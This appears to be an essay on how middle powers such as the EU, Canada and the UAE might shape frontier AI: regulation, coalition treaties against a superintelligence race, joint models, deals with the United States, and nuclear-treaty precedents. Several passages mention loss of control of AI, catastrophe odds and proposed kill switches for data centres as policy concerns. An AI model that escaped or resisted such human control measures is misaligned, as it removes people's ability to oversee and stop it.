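The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, order changes or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

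Whether these rules protect anyone outside Europe depends on whether companies change the model or only the paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe arguments for both outcomes. A company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments only for European customers. But most of the safety measures in the EU's code of practice concern the model itself, and a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that follow the code might apply those measures worldwide.

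Market power is better suited to requiring tests of AI than to stopping a race to build it. A company that earns a fifth of its income in Europe would leave rather than accept a rule that cost it more than that. The EU's AI Act also leaves gaps where AI may be most dangerous. It exempts AI made solely for military or national security purposes. It mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it may not reach a laboratory's most capable system if the laboratory keeps it in America and uses it only for research.

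More countries could join in to raise the cost of leaving. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developers accept safety tests and independent audits. That would require a lot of new law. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were legally binding, and that only the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

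### A coalition against racing

Conjecture's 2025 paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would accept inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft treaty. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing AI services from them. States that continued dangerous research would face sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

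The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so no member would have to confront a superpower almost alone. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Each penalty would have a published trigger, and all members would impose it together, which would spread the effects of any retaliation among them. Conjecture hopes that one superpower would eventually join, leaving the other isolated.

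According to the paper, sanctions would work best early, although that is when governments are least convinced they need them. Once a superpower thought superintelligence was near, it might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at total victory.

Governments' actions so far have been much milder. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before release and an international body that could verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, but it includes no penalties.

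In November nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Three of them, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had also signed a document in September asking for tighter control of frontier AI. The two positions are compatible, but they suggest that these governments want to influence Washington without opposing it.

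### A frontier model of their own

Leicht thinks a country needs its own frontier model if it is certain that frontier AI will decide its future and it can't rely on access to American models. In an interview with Reed (2026), he estimated that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea together produce more than $30 trillion a year, so this would take about 0.4% of their output each year. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

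The larger obstacle is that the project would need American help to become independent of America. Leicht estimates that it would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States could refuse to export. Its engineers would probably need American coding agents at first. The United States could also retaliate in other areas, for instance by sharing less intelligence about the war in Ukraine. Leicht doubts that the project will happen.

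Cooperation so far has been much smaller. In October 2026 Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in its AI company Cohere, according to AM800 CKLW's *PM Carney, von der Leyen float ‘associate member’ status at Canada-EU summit*. That is well under 1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier model would cost. At the same summit, the EU welcomed Canada into its shared supercomputing programme, according to The Brussels Times's *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*. The European Council on Foreign Relations's *Capability club* suggests that middle powers also bet on different approaches to AI, which might be cheaper if today's methods reach their limits.

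In the RAND essay *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that AI will frustrate countries that hope to stop depending on others. They think middle powers may fall further behind, but they expect the leading powers to keep needing foreign resources and partners too, which would leave middle powers something to bargain with.

A joint model would protect its owners against domination but could make loss of control more likely. If each laboratory had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a sixth laboratory to five would raise the overall chance from about 23% to 26%. A government that fears extinction more than American power has good reason to spend its money on something else.

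### Siding with a great power

A middle power can also trade something a great power wants for protection and access to AI. The UAE has done this with capital, energy and sites for American data centres. Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner of the United States and points to the UAE's access to advanced models.

Leicht recommends making such deals with American companies rather than with the White House. A country would build data centres for the companies quickly, and in return they would promise to sell it whatever they sold at home. The companies would then have their own reasons to oppose a cut-off. But their promise would not protect the country from a government order like the one in June, which Anthropic had to obey.

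A Forethought essay on how middle powers can avoid getting trounced recommends supporting the United States while keeping the option of turning to China. If the United States denied its allies frontier AI, they could threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China. This threat would be most believable from a country that didn't need American protection. Taiwan could hardly make it, because China claims the island. The essay also proposes that allies hold kill switches for American data centres, and that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack those allies. It concedes that a truly binding refusal might require the United States to hand political and military power to AI permanently.

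In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would only make Europe more dependent on them. Hosting an ally's computers can also make a country a target. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, as Tech Policy Press reports in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*.

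Conjecture calls relying on a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a terrible war and then continues to respect its ally. If the chances of these were 60%, 85%, 90% and 70%, each assuming the earlier conditions were met, the wager would pay off about a third of the time. A loyal ally can do little to help its patron keep control of its AI or avoid war unless its support also gives it a say in how fast the patron develops AI.

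### Could they restrain the great powers?

The countries that control the strongest choke points are also among those that most need American protection. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and most European countries rely on NATO. An American president could threaten to withdraw that protection without mentioning AI.

Each member of a coalition would also be tempted to leave. Suppose 20 countries each think the race has a 10% chance of destroying them, a loss they value at 20 years of national income. Each member raises the coalition's chance of stopping the race by two percentage points, and membership costs each 5% of one year's income. By staying, a member would reduce its own expected loss by 4% of a year's income, which is less than it pays.

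- A country's own membership is worth 4% of a year's income to it, so leaving saves it slightly more than it loses.
- If all 20 stay, each gains 80% of a year's income for the same 5%.

Members would find it worthwhile to stay if leaving carried a fine of just over 1% of a year's income. But the United States could offer one important member, such as the Netherlands, a reward larger than any fine the others could threaten.

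The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best reason to think such a coalition could hold together. Ireland began the campaign for it in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. Non-aligned countries such as Sweden, India and Mexico then insisted that the nuclear powers accept obligations too. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 had no binding article on disarmament, but Mexico and others got one added.

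Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the nuclear powers recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of the states without nuclear weapons could have gained an advantage over their neighbours by building a bomb, but nearly all have kept their promise not to. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine.

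The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained the superpowers much less than it restrained other countries. Together the superpowers had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. They supported the treaty largely because it kept other countries from getting the bomb, and the United States helped enforce it, for instance by pressing South Korea to give up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s. A treaty against superintelligence would require the two strongest states to give up something they are building themselves, and nobody could put comparable pressure on them.

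Conjecture's paper also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, a closer precedent for putting pressure on a great power. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned the Senate that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the threat to trade helped win over reluctant senators to a policy the president supported. Middle powers might use trade restrictions in the same way to build support for an AI agreement once an American or Chinese government wanted one.
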